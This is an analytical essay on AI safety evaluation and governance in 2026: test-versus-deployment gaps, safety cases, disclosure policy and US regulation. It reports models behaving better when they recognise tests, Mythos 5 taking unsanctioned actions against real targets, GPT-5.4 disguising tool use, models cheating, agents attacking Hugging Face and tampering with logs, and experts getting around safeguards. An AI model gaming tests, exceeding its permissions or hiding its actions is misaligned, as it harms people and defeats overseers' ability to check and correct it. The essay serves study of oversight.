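In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found a gap in the other direction. They compared six models in safety tests and in similar real work, looking at long tasks in which an agent meets a warning, restriction or obstacle and has to decide what to do. All six models made the right decision less often in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for changed the results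 substantially, and correct and false descriptions had opposite effects. The gap was largest in models that most often guessed the test's purpose wrongly.

These findings are compatible because the researchers studied different models and situations. Together they mean that a certifier cannot allow for awareness by subtracting a fixed amount from a model's safety score.

Testers can still learn a lot from bad behaviour. In the incident during AISI's cyber tests in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The model often reasoned that the real people it targeted were part of a simulation. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the test and found that the model's reasons for thinking so were invalid. The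 model also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model appears to think nothing is real.

Good behaviour can't be judged as generously. If Mythos 5 had behaved well in all 43 runs, the rule of three would have put its rate of unsanctioned action below about 7%, but only in situations that the model interpreted in the same way. A certifier would still need to find out how the model would act when it was sure that the people were real.

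### How well tests predict real use

The most direct way to judge a test is to use it to predict how a model will behave after release, then check the prediction. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues did this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, using about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They took real conversations with an older model, removed the last reply from each and had the new model write a replacement. An AI grader then counted how many replies showed each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as lying about tools or producing forbidden sexual content. After the new model's release, the researchers repeated the count on its real conversations.

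They compared this simulation with a set of difficult prompts that OpenAI already used for system cards and launch decisions. The comparison covered 13 cases in which the rate of some kind of forbidden content later changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of them. The difficult prompts did so in 7, which is about what guessing would achieve, although 13 cases is a small sample.

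The simulation also estimated fairly well how often misbehaviour would occur. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that half of the estimates were within a factor of 1.5 of the real rate. The largest error for GPT-5.4 concerned how often it would secretly use its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The researchers predicted 1.7 times in 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They think most of the large errors came from differences between the simulation and the real service, which engineers could reduce.

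For GPT-5.4, the researchers compared the simulation with a much simpler method, which assumed that each kind of misbehaviour would be exactly as common as in the previous model. The simulation came closer in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was no better. It was more useful where behaviour had changed substantially, which is where a certifier most needs a warning. It came closer in 8 of those 11 categories.

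The simulation largely avoided evaluation awareness. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own conversations and tests, it labelled at least 98.9% of records in every group of traditional tests as tests. It gave the same label to 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones.

But the method cannot reliably find very rare failures. OpenAI says its experiments could not measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. At that rate, ten million messages could contain 50 failures. A catastrophic failure that happens once in ten million conversations would have about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million. OpenAI therefore also wants targeted tests for rare and severe dangers.

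Outside testers are at a further disadvantage because, as OpenAI acknowledges, private conversations are often available only to the company that runs the model. When Williams and colleagues used 100,000 public conversations from 2023 and 2024 instead, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, and they could pick the better-behaved of two models about 64% of the time. An independent certifier could use public conversations as a rough check on a developer's figures, but would probably need the private data to decide whether to certify a model.

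### Levels and trends

A certifier needs to know how large a danger is, such as whether a model misbehaves in fewer than one task in a thousand. Someone informing the public can often use a trend instead. The trend can still be right if all the measurements are wrong by the same proportion.

The table shows three invented models, each of which misbehaves more often in real use than the one before. In one column, tests always reveal half of the true rate. In the other, they reveal 50% of it for the first model, 30% for the second and 15% for the third, because each model is better than the last at recognising tests and behaves better when it recognises one.

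| Model | True rate of misbehaviour | Measured rate, constant bias | Measured rate, growing bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 8% | 4% | 4% |
| Second | 10% | 5% | 3% |
| Third | 12% | 6% | 1.8% |

Readers would correctly learn that misbehaviour had risen by half if the bias were constant, but a growing bias would make it appear to have fallen by more than half.

A small experiment suggests that this can happen with real models. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a forum post, measured how often two Anthropic models cheated on a staged task. Claude Fable 5.1 cheated in 57% of runs and Fable 5.2 in 34%. When the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a test of behaviour, the figures were 53% and 7%. The newer model therefore cheated about 40% less often than the older one without the line and almost 90% less often with it, so the size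 of the improvement clearly depended on whether the models were told about the test. The result is tentative because it comes from one task and a few days' work.

Models newer than Mythos 5 behaved better in AISI's recreated tests, and AISI and Anthropic have had a similar disagreement about them. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the two organizations differ over whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. Until someone settles this, the public can't be sure that the improvement is good news.

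Combining results from many models does not solve the problem, because averaging cancels out some random error but not a bias that all the models share. Comparisons between countries can also shift as evaluation awareness changes. Chow (2026) reported in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly American levels within a few months. A chart that appeared to show Chinese models catching up on good behaviour over that period would be hard to interpret.

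Measured trends in ability are less vulnerable to models recognising tests. A model that breaks into a test network has the skill to do so even if it knows it is being tested, so hacking results and METR's time horizons remain useful as minimum estimates. But how far they underestimate ability can change when testers allow more computing power, so part of an apparent jump in ability may come from that change.

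AISI's work on safeguards shows a trend that readers can use without a verdict on whether each model is safe. The time its experts needed to find a general way around a model's safety rules rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, about a 40-fold improvement, according to *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. The experts still got around the safeguards of every system they tested. Readers can reasonably conclude that safeguards have improved a great deal, but a certifier who required models to resist all such attacks would have to fail every model tested.

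People who assess the whole field can also reduce the problem by measuring the bias each time. OpenAI has begun to track the gap that Hsu and Arnesen found between tests and real work. If evaluators published that gap for every generation of models, readers could tell whether a falling rate of misbehaviour was probably real. Aggregate assessments can also include incidents from real use, which do not depend on how a model behaves in a test. But these remedies work less well for reassuring conclusions, which are claims about the level of danger rather than how it is changing.

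### Safety cases

Supporters of certification can reply that no sensible regulator relies on tests alone. The FDA's advice on monitoring drugs after approval, *Guidance for Industry*, calls the evidence from later patients critical. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* describes a similar combination for AI, in which people audit models before release, monitor them in use and investigate incidents.

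A safety case brings these measures together in one argument. Its writers begin with a claim about a system in a specific setting, such as "criminals will rarely succeed in using this model to attack hospitals through our service". They divide it into smaller claims and give the evidence and assumptions for each. Reviewers can then look for the weakest part of the argument instead of judging a long list of test scores.

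For example, Heron, the hypothetical model, is able to break into company networks, so its developer cannot base its argument on a lack of ability. The developer can instead argue that Heron's filters stop all but 1% of serious attempts at misuse, and that its monitors catch all but 5% of the rest before any damage. If both claims are true, criminals would succeed in 0.05% of serious attempts, or 5 in 10,000.

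Testing the whole system directly to that standard would take 6,000 attempts without a success. Testing the parts separately would take only about 300 trials of the filters and 60 of the monitors, all without a failure. But this assumes that the monitors work just as well on the cleverest attempts, which are the ones that get past the filters. If the monitors missed half of those, criminals would succeed 50 times in 10,000 attempts instead of 5. The developer should therefore test the monitors specifically on attempts that have got past the filters.

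Limits on use can strengthen the case further. The developer might offer Heron's hacking abilities only to customers whose identities it has checked, or begin with a few hundred users and expand only if nothing goes wrong. A certifier would need much weaker evidence to approve a release to a few hundred users than to ten million.

This reply is persuasive for harms that are fairly common and recoverable. If a model gives bad financial advice in one conversation in 10,000, the developer will soon notice and can correct it. Monitoring after release helps much less if the first serious failure is a catastrophe, or if the developer does not control every copy of the model.

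The monitors may also become less reliable. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) tracked the properties that let people catch an AI agent doing something undesirable. They found that many of these properties were weakening, some faster than they had expected. A safety case that depends on good monitoring might therefore need new evidence within months.

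Safety cases have failed in other industries. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Engineers had completed a safety case for the aircraft the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that the engineers had missed serious dangers, partly because many of the people involved assumed that an aircraft that had been in service for 30 years must be safe. AI developers could make the same mistake with a model that has passed many tests, especially if the people writing the safety case want to release it.

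Publishing assumptions, as Barnett and Thiergart propose, would help because outsiders could challenge a weak assumption before an accident exposed it. A certifier could also make each important assumption a condition of approval, much as Brundage and colleagues propose for audits of companies. Heron's certificate might lapse if its monitors missed more than 5% of test attacks in any month, or if the developer let customers connect Heron to tools the testers had not tried.

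## Whether public information changes what companies and governments do

Publishing a finding about overall danger makes people safer only if someone else reads it and acts on it, because the evaluators, unlike a certifier, have no approval to withhold.

### From a finding to an action

For a safety finding to change what companies or governments do, somebody has to produce it, people who could reduce the danger have to notice, understand and believe it, and at least one of them has to act. If each of these five steps succeeded 70% of the time, to use an invented figure, all five would succeed only about 17% of the time (0.7⁵).

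Evaluators may fail at the first step, getting evidence. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, two experts quoted by Common Dreams said no US government agency had both the mandate and the expertise to investigate. As far as they knew, everyone who had examined the incident had needed OpenAI's consent. At a Senate hearing in September, Senator Andy Kim worried that companies may never report many such incidents.

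People can also overlook a warning in front of them. California requires businesses to post notices about chemicals that cause cancer, but people often ignore them, according to *Rethinking Environmental Disclosure*, a law review article. Other readers may notice a figure but misunderstand it, or suspect that a company is advertising its product by calling it dangerous. Those who believe a warning may have no power to act on it, or may think that acting would cost too much.

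### Toxic releases from American factories

After a disaster at a chemical plant in Bhopal, India, Congress passed a law in 1986 that made American factories publish their releases of certain toxic chemicals every year. The resulting Toxics Release Inventory did not require factories to release less. Congress expected neighbours, customers and campaigners to pressure polluters, according to The Regulatory Review's *Toxics Release Inventory* (2012).

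Reported releases fell by 43% between 1988 and 1999, and policymakers judged the inventory a great success. But publicity was not the only possible cause, because Congress and many states also introduced programmes to prevent pollution, which cut releases too. Factories also reported their own figures, so actual releases may have fallen by less than 43%.

*Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions*, a study of petroleum refineries, tested whether publicity led investors to punish polluters by checking whether oil companies' share prices dropped when the emissions figures came out. It found no significant drop. The study concluded that people had overstated the inventory's effect, and that refineries most probably cut their emissions because state and local governments used the figures.

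How those governments used the figures also mattered. *Information Disclosure Policy* found that when states only spread the data more widely, factories released fewer pounds of chemicals but health risks hardly changed. When states processed the data, health risks fell significantly. A pound of one chemical can do far more harm than a pound of another. If a factory stops releasing 1,000 pounds of a mild solvent but releases 10 extra pounds of something 500 times as toxic, its total falls by 990 pounds but its neighbours are worse off. An AI developer could similarly reduce a published rate of minor misbehaviour while rare, severe misbehaviour became more common.

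*Rethinking Environmental Disclosure* reviewed several environmental disclosure programmes and concluded that most fail to improve the environment. Those that work best are backed by legal mechanisms, such as a right for citizens to sue. Disclosure works more easily for company accounts, because investors and their advisers look for the figures and can trade on them at once, while few people look up data on a nearby factory.

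### Hygiene grades in restaurant windows

In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of filthy restaurant kitchens. A month later the county voted to make restaurants display their health inspection results as a letter grade. Inspectors had visited for years, but customers had not seen the scores.

In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, Jin and Leslie studied 13,544 restaurants from 1996 to 1998. Cities within the county adopted the rule at different times, which made it easier to separate the effect of the grades from other changes. They estimated that the grades raised inspection scores by about 5%. A restaurant's score had no effect on its revenue before the change, but afterwards restaurants with an A took in 5% more than those with a B. Hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by 20%, which Jin and Leslie could not fully explain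 by customers moving to cleaner restaurants.

That last figure became famous but is now in serious doubt. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, pointed out that the largest salmonella outbreak in California's history had hit the south of the state before the grades were introduced, so illness would have fallen afterwards even without them. They found the same apparent effect in neighbouring counties that had not changed their grading.

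In a reply, Jin and Leslie (2019) maintained that admissions fell in Los Angeles compared with the rest of California, but acknowledged that the difference was not statistically significant when they compared Los Angeles only with other southern counties. They suggested that the grades might have improved hygiene in those counties too. This is possible, but the end of an outbreak would produce the same pattern. Because a few outbreaks cause most of the hospital admissions, even better-designed studies could miss a large effect, according to Ho and colleagues. The health benefit may be real, but nobody has shown it convincingly.

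The evidence that customers respond to grades is stronger. *Digitizing Disclosure* describes an experiment with San Francisco and the review site Yelp. Posting hygiene scores on Yelp, where customers saw them while choosing a restaurant, reduced intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants by 12% compared with restaurants that scored better. A prominent alert on the worst restaurants reduced purchase intentions by a further 9%, and restaurants with an alert were less likely to get a second one.

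Publishing grades also puts pressure on the inspectors who award them. Research by Daniel Ho found grade inflation in San Diego's restaurant inspections and inconsistent scores in New York's, according to the Transparency Policy Project. AI evaluators who rely on developers for access would probably feel the same pressure.

### Climate reports as a closer comparison

Climate change is a better comparison for AI risk than restaurant grades are. A diner who sees a C in the window can eat somewhere else, but nobody can avoid a loss of control over AI by going elsewhere. Like a public evaluation of overall AI danger, the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) describe a danger that everyone shares, and the IPCC has no power to make anyone act.

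The IPCC published its first assessment in 1990, and governments agreed a climate treaty two years later. Many countries have since passed climate laws and subsidised clean energy. Yet carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels are now more than 50% higher than in 1990, though they might have grown even more without the reports. Most governments have said for decades that they believe the science, so the failure has mainly been in acting on it, because a country that cuts emissions pays the cost itself but shares the benefit with everyone.

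Scientists who warned about the ozone layer had more success. British researchers reported a hole in it over Antarctica in 1985, and in 1987 governments agreed to limit the chemicals responsible. Only a few companies made those chemicals, and they could develop substitutes. Frontier AI also has few producers, but no harmless substitute would give countries the same economic and military advantages. AI changes much faster than the climate, so a warning that takes ten years to produce a treaty would probably come too late.

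### What followed the Mythos Preview announcement

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not make Claude Mythos Preview generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) explained that the model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw had been in OpenBSD, a system known for its security, for 27 years. Anthropic gave 11 partner organisations and more than 40 others access to the model so they could find and repair flaws before similar models spread.

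The US government's attitude then changed quickly. President Trump had revoked his predecessor's order on AI safety tests on his first day in office. By 5 May, the White House was considering an executive order that would give the government a formal role in vetting new models before release, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). Bloomberg's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026) reported that Kevin Hassett made his comparison with the FDA a day later, while discussing models like Mythos. The New York Times also traced the reversal to Mythos, according to The Decoder.

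This is good evidence that the model's abilities changed what officials did, but much weaker evidence that publicity did, because the government knew about the model before it was announced. Reuters' *Vance, Bessent questioned tech giants on AI security before Anthropic's Mythos release* (2026) reported that the vice president and the treasury secretary had questioned the heads of leading AI companies a week before the announcement. Anthropic had also briefed senior officials privately. On the day of the announcement, the treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve met the heads of large banks to warn them about Mythos.

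Banks also influenced officials. *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent’s AI worries* (Mueller, 2026) reported that financial institutions had warned the treasury secretary that advanced models could threaten the systems they use to send each other money. Officials might therefore have begun work on vetting even if Anthropic had told only them. The public announcement was probably more useful to people outside those meetings, such as legislators, foreign governments and smaller companies.

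Earlier public evidence had produced no comparable response. AISI published trends in models' hacking ability in December 2025, and IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* notes that models had shown sophisticated hacking skills throughout that year. Officials may find it easier to act on one alarming product than on a steady upward trend. Anthropic's warning was also more believable than most because the company was giving up sales to issue it, although it gained considerable attention too.

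The urgency weakened. Other officials soon had to retreat from the idea of an "FDA for AI", and by 13 May infighting had stalled the order, according to Axios' *AI executive action stalled by infighting* (2026). An order followed in June, but the tests the White House finalised in August were voluntary.

### METR's findings in the Senate

METR's warnings about AI agents did not prevent the attack on Hugging Face. Its industry-wide report, published in May 2026, gave a general warning. In late June METR reported that GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, but OpenAI had less than two weeks to respond before it began the test that led to the attack.

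Members of Congress reacted to the attack before METR had investigated it. OpenAI disclosed its agents' role on 21 July. Within days, House members had proposed mandatory outside audits and giving federal authorities the power to halt AI models, according to a Reuters story republished by Rep. Lieu's office. METR's investigation was published in August and corrected early reports, such as one in Fortune (2026), that the models were trying to steal the answers to a test.

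METR's president, Chris Painter, told a Senate subcommittee on 30 September that the agents had spent days trying to hide their cheating, partly by interfering with logs (Liu 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). The chairman, Josh Hawley, argued that companies should pay for the damage their agents cause. But he had announced a liability bill the day before, so the testimony can't have led to the bill. He had also opened his investigation earlier, amid an outcry over a former Anthropic researcher's statement that AI "could kill us all" (Washington Examiner, *Josh Hawley opens investigation into OpenAI agents hacking Hugging Face*).

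Senators did not seriously dispute METR's findings, but they disagreed about what to do. Gary Peters and Joni Ernst, from opposite parties, both feared that slowing down would help China. Ruben Gallego doubted that China's government, which tightly controls the internet, would let AI agents operate unchecked. More facts about the agents would not have settled this disagreement about China. According to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026), most Republicans on the panel stressed competition with China, while the Democrats concentrated on mandatory safety standards.

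Congress had not yet changed the law. In a letter that August, Casar, Ramirez and colleagues said Congress had "completely failed to respond" to the threats from AI development. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were still pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill in mid-September. But a few months is a short time for a legislature, and Congress took until 1938 to respond to the Elixir Sulfanilamide deaths of 1937.

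Others could act under existing laws. By late September, 42 state attorneys general had opened an investigation, and an advocacy group had sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law. OpenAI called the lawsuit meritless. The Next Web's *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* reported that OpenAI had asked Congress for mandatory safety rules, including written notice whenever a model gets around security controls. The early response fits the evidence from environmental law, since people who already had legal powers were the quickest to use the information.

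Some people can protect themselves without waiting for government action. Kurt Gaudette of the security company Dragos described an attack on a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, in which an AI system rapidly tried thousands of passwords. The attempt failed because the utility had changed its default passwords. A public warning that persuades other utilities to do the same could prevent attacks.

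### The costs of publicity

A simple chart reaches more people than a long report, but it is easy to misread. A model with a 12-hour time horizon would fail at about half of the tasks that take a person 12 hours, but a reader may conclude that it can reliably do any of them. On METR's curve, with the steepness b again set to 1 for illustration, the model would be 90% reliable only on tasks of 80 minutes or less, and 98% reliable on tasks of about 15 minutes.

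Readers can also be wrongly reassured. If a chart of time horizons flattened above 16 hours, the reason might be that METR had run out of hard tasks. Evaluators can reduce both mistakes by publishing the 50% and 90% figures together and marking where the test stops working.

Publicity can also encourage the race that worries the evaluators. Rivals learn from an announcement that a dangerous ability is achievable and that governments take it seriously. Anthropic wrote in its announcement that the hacking abilities were another reason for the United States and its allies to keep "a decisive lead in AI technology". OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos within weeks, but this is poor evidence that publicity encouraged the race, because OpenAI could hardly have planned and trained a new model in that time. The senators' remarks about China are better evidence that people can hear a warning and want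 to go faster.

Attackers read public reports too. Details of an unrepaired software flaw would help them immediately, but they would learn little from a trend in models' hacking ability that they couldn't learn by trying the models. Anthropic reported flaws privately to the people who maintain the software and publicly described only some of the repaired ones. For many others, it published a cryptographic hash, a string of characters computed from the details of the flaw. Nobody can work out the flaw from the hash, but once Anthropic releases the details, anyone can check that they match what it had in April.

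Alarm also fades. Sam Altman of OpenAI once proposed to Congress that a new agency license powerful AI systems. Two years later, according to thezvi's *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, he told a Senate hearing that requiring approval before release would be "disastrous". By autumn 2026 OpenAI wanted mandatory rules again, though not necessarily approval before release. Regular reports could help keep attention on a danger between incidents, or readers might get used to them. A legislature could avoid relying on attention by writing the response into law beforehand, for example by requiring stronger safeguards once evaluators report that a model has a certain ability.

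Perhaps the most serious drawback of publicity is that companies may stop looking for problems. After the Hugging Face attack became public, OpenAI faced investigations and a lawsuit, and other companies may conclude that it is safer not to investigate their agents too closely. Customers can't easily tell from a company's silence whether it has stopped looking. In 2011, Maricopa County in Arizona let restaurants choose whether to receive a hygiene grade, and those that declined were not simply the dirtiest. Governments could require companies to run certain tests and report the results, and punish them more lightly for problems they disclose promptly.

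### Delayed and tiered disclosure

Many of these drawbacks depend on who receives the information and when. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers give different information to different groups. Governments would receive the most, including plans for future training runs. Other developers and independent experts would receive information about risks, near misses and safeguards, but not commercially sensitive details of how a company builds its models. A developer would receive other companies' reports only if it contributed its own, which gives companies a reason to take part.

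This plan has no separate place for the public. The table adds one and also includes software maintainers, as in Anthropic's handling of the flaws.

| Recipient | Information | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Software maintainers | Full details of flaws in their own products | At once |
| Governments | Training plans, current uses, test results and incidents | At once for serious incidents, otherwise regularly |
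| Vetted experts and participating developers | Test results, near misses and safeguards | Soon afterwards |
| The public | What AI can now do, the test conditions and the trend | As soon as the information would help defenders more than attackers |

Private briefings can go wrong if nobody records them. Notice & Comment's *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings* criticises the 7 April meeting with the banks for producing no written record or public statement. The banks left without knowing what the government expected of them. The article proposes that officials give everyone at such meetings a confidential written summary, which each organisation would have to pass to its board's risk committee.

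A confidential summary would help the banks but not a small hospital that wasn't invited to see it. Any delay in publishing also has to end on a fixed date or after a specific event, such as a flaw being fixed, because a company can always find another reason to wait. Evaluators could announce at the start that they are withholding something and say when they expect to publish it.

### A danger estimate compared with a pass or fail

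A pass mark gives the strongest incentive to those just below it. In Los Angeles, a restaurant needed 90 points for an A, so moving from 89 to 90 could bring in more customers, while moving from 95 to 99 left its posted grade unchanged. An AI developer whose model narrowly failed would work hard to fix it, because its revenue would depend on passing. Once the model had passed, the developer would have little commercial reason to make it safer and a strong reason to press the certifier for an easier test.

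A published estimate of danger can reward every improvement, but an estimate for the whole industry gives each company little credit for its own. In the example of four invented companies, separate 2% risks of an accident combine to 7.8%. If one company spends heavily and halves its own risk, the combined figure falls only to 6.8%, and the other three look better too without having spent anything. Evaluators could strengthen the incentive by publishing each company's share of the risk, provided they could measure those shares precisely enough to show real differences between companies.

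Under certification, a developer that skips a required test cannot sell its model, but under voluntary reporting, skipping the test lets the developer avoid an embarrassing result. It may then look safer than a rival that tested carefully and published what it found.

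## What current laws and official programmes require

Among the governments that matter most to frontier AI, only China's requires companies to pass an official check before offering a model to the public, and that check mainly concerns the content of the model's answers. American and European officials can stop a company from offering a model in some circumstances, but companies do not need their approval first. None of the main laws now in force requires an official body to estimate the overall danger from AI development.

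### How "proven safe" became a voluntary order

In May 2026 the United States briefly seemed about to adopt much stricter rules. On 6 May, a month after the Mythos Preview announcement, Kevin Hassett said the White House was studying an order for models that might create security weaknesses. Bloomberg quoted him as saying that companies would release such models "after they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug".

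A draft order that leaked later that month required no proof of safety. Developers could voluntarily show officials a model up to 90 days before release, and the draft expressly ruled out licensing. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *AI Governance by Phone Call*, call it about as mild a measure as the government could have written.

President Trump was due to sign it on 21 May, but the White House cancelled the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had phoned him that morning, reportedly to pass on the industry's fear that a voluntary review would become licensing in practice. Trump told reporters he did not want to endanger America's lead over China.

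The president signed a revised order on 2 June without a ceremony, according to PBS News. *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security* (Daily, Halse and colleagues, 2026) reported that the White House denied it was overseeing AI models and said that doing so would harm free speech and innovation.

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an order whose final text appears in the Federal Register, directs agencies to develop a classified benchmark of models' hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence and protects government systems, decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". A developer can request this decision and then give the government access to the model, but both steps are voluntary. The order expressly does not authorise any "mandatory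 governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

The text sets the access period at up to 30 days before the developer releases the model to "other trusted partners", meaning organisations that receive it early to strengthen their defences. A developer that gives partners the model three weeks before the public could show it to the government up to 51 days before the launch. Many news reports instead described the period as up to 30 days before public release.

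Under the order, the government can neither require a test nor refuse a release because of the result. Carpenter and Ezell consider both powers essential to approval. The benchmark covers only hacking, so the ability to help someone make a pathogen would not make a model a covered model.

Much of the order concerns defence. It sets up a Treasury-led clearinghouse to find software flaws and coordinate repairs, and it directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools. Testing under the order mainly serves to warn selected defenders. This is closer to informing than to certifying, but the public does not receive the warnings.

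### The models that went offline in June

On 12 June, ten days after the signing, the government stopped two models by other means when it ordered Anthropic to prevent foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had released Fable widely that week, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Anthropic Said Friday it Took Its Latest AI Models Offline* (2026).

Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* explains that the company disabled both models for all customers. The law firm advised other developers to consider whether they needed ways to check their users' nationality. While the directive was in force, officials worked with Anthropic to improve the models' security, Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. The Commerce Department ended the directive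 on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*.

The government used export-control law to keep two models off the market for 18 days. The effect resembled a drug regulator's refusal more than anything in the order did. But unlike a drug company, Anthropic had no published standard to meet, and its customers lost a product they were already using.

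Officials also reviewed each partner who could use GPT-5.6 when it first came out, according to 高 (2026), in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*. Jessica Ji of CSET called the American approach a soft compliance system, saying a company could not really refuse to cooperate once the White House considered its model a security risk. Five Democratic senators asked the White House what criteria it used and questioned the basis for the directive against Anthropic.

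Frazier and Rozenshtein warned in May that, without an order, officials would still get access to models, but through informal channels and on terms that changed from case to case. The government then signed an order and used informal pressure as well.

### A testing framework that the public cannot read

Officials completed the voluntary framework in early August and discussed it with invited companies at the White House on 4 August. They decided not to publish it.

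Some of the framework's contents soon leaked. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it applies to closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either condition. Several officials take part in each review, and no single office is in charge. During the review, the developer must store the model in a high-security environment, limit its employees' access and log who uses it. These rules address internal use, which most approval proposals neglect. But officials encouraged companies to submit models when they were close to public release, and by then staff may have been using them for months.

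The framework excludes open models. A policy adviser quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) said it was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen, the open models from Moonshot and Alibaba. This leaves a large gap, since attackers' tools in the autumn included cheap open models.

Fortune (2026) reported that neither the public nor much of the industry knows the framework's thresholds, which models it covers or who the trusted partners are. Companies that were not briefed may decide not to volunteer because they know too little about the process, according to Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026). Stan's *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026) noted that large companies were well represented at the August meeting, while officials largely left open-source developers out of the preview.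 A coalition of groups from the left and right asked the White House to publish the text. Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, sued for the documents and reached an agreement with the government in September, but the administration then declined to produce key ones, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

Officials have a reasonable case for keeping the test tasks secret, as AISI does. They could still publish findings about named models, as AISI also does, and they could publish the definition of a covered model.

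Because of this secrecy, a hospital choosing between two models cannot find out whether officials reviewed either of them or what the review covered, and citizens learn nothing about whether AI in general is becoming more dangerous. The framework mixes certification with informing the public. Officials examine individual models as a certifier would but issue no certificate, and they keep most of the evidence they gather about danger inside the government.

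The Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that a White House office had begun receiving informal reports from the centre's staff, which raised concerns about the centre's independence. Those concerns matter whether evaluations are used to certify models or to inform the public, because a test result is less useful to anyone who suspects that politicians influenced it.

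### The FRONTIER Act

A bill before Congress goes much further. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) on 23 July 2026 with five cosponsors from both parties, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The bill covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and uses company thresholds to give more duties to those that earn and spend more. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan sets out three tiers, each adding to the duties of the one before.

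| Tier | Revenue and AI spending over 36 months | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | Publish a report on each new or substantially changed model; report serious incidents |
| Large frontier developer | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending | Publish a risk framework; hire an outside auditor every year; report on risks from internal use |
| Very large frontier developer | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending | Keep a licensed assessor, who judges whether the company's precautions are good enough |

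Under the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, licensed assessors would judge whether a company's precautions are good enough for the benefits of its models to outweigh their catastrophic risks, including risks from internal use. This resembles the FDA's comparison of benefits and harms, but a company could release a model without waiting for the assessor's opinion. The assessor would report at least every six months to the company and a new Commerce Department official at the same time, so the company could not keep a bad report from the government.

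The bill also includes a measure meant to prevent developers from shopping around for a lenient assessor. The official would have to revoke an assessor's licence if models it had verified turned out to have inadequate precautions, unless the assessor had found the problem and recommended a good enough remedy. Developers would still choose their own assessors, however.

If an assessor found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, so together they could suspend a model for about four and a half months before the secretary needed a new finding. The company could demand a hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court.

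This is an emergency measure rather than an approval system, because a model could go on sale unless somebody found an imminent danger. It would be the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. Officials might still issue another export-control directive by giving a different reason for it.

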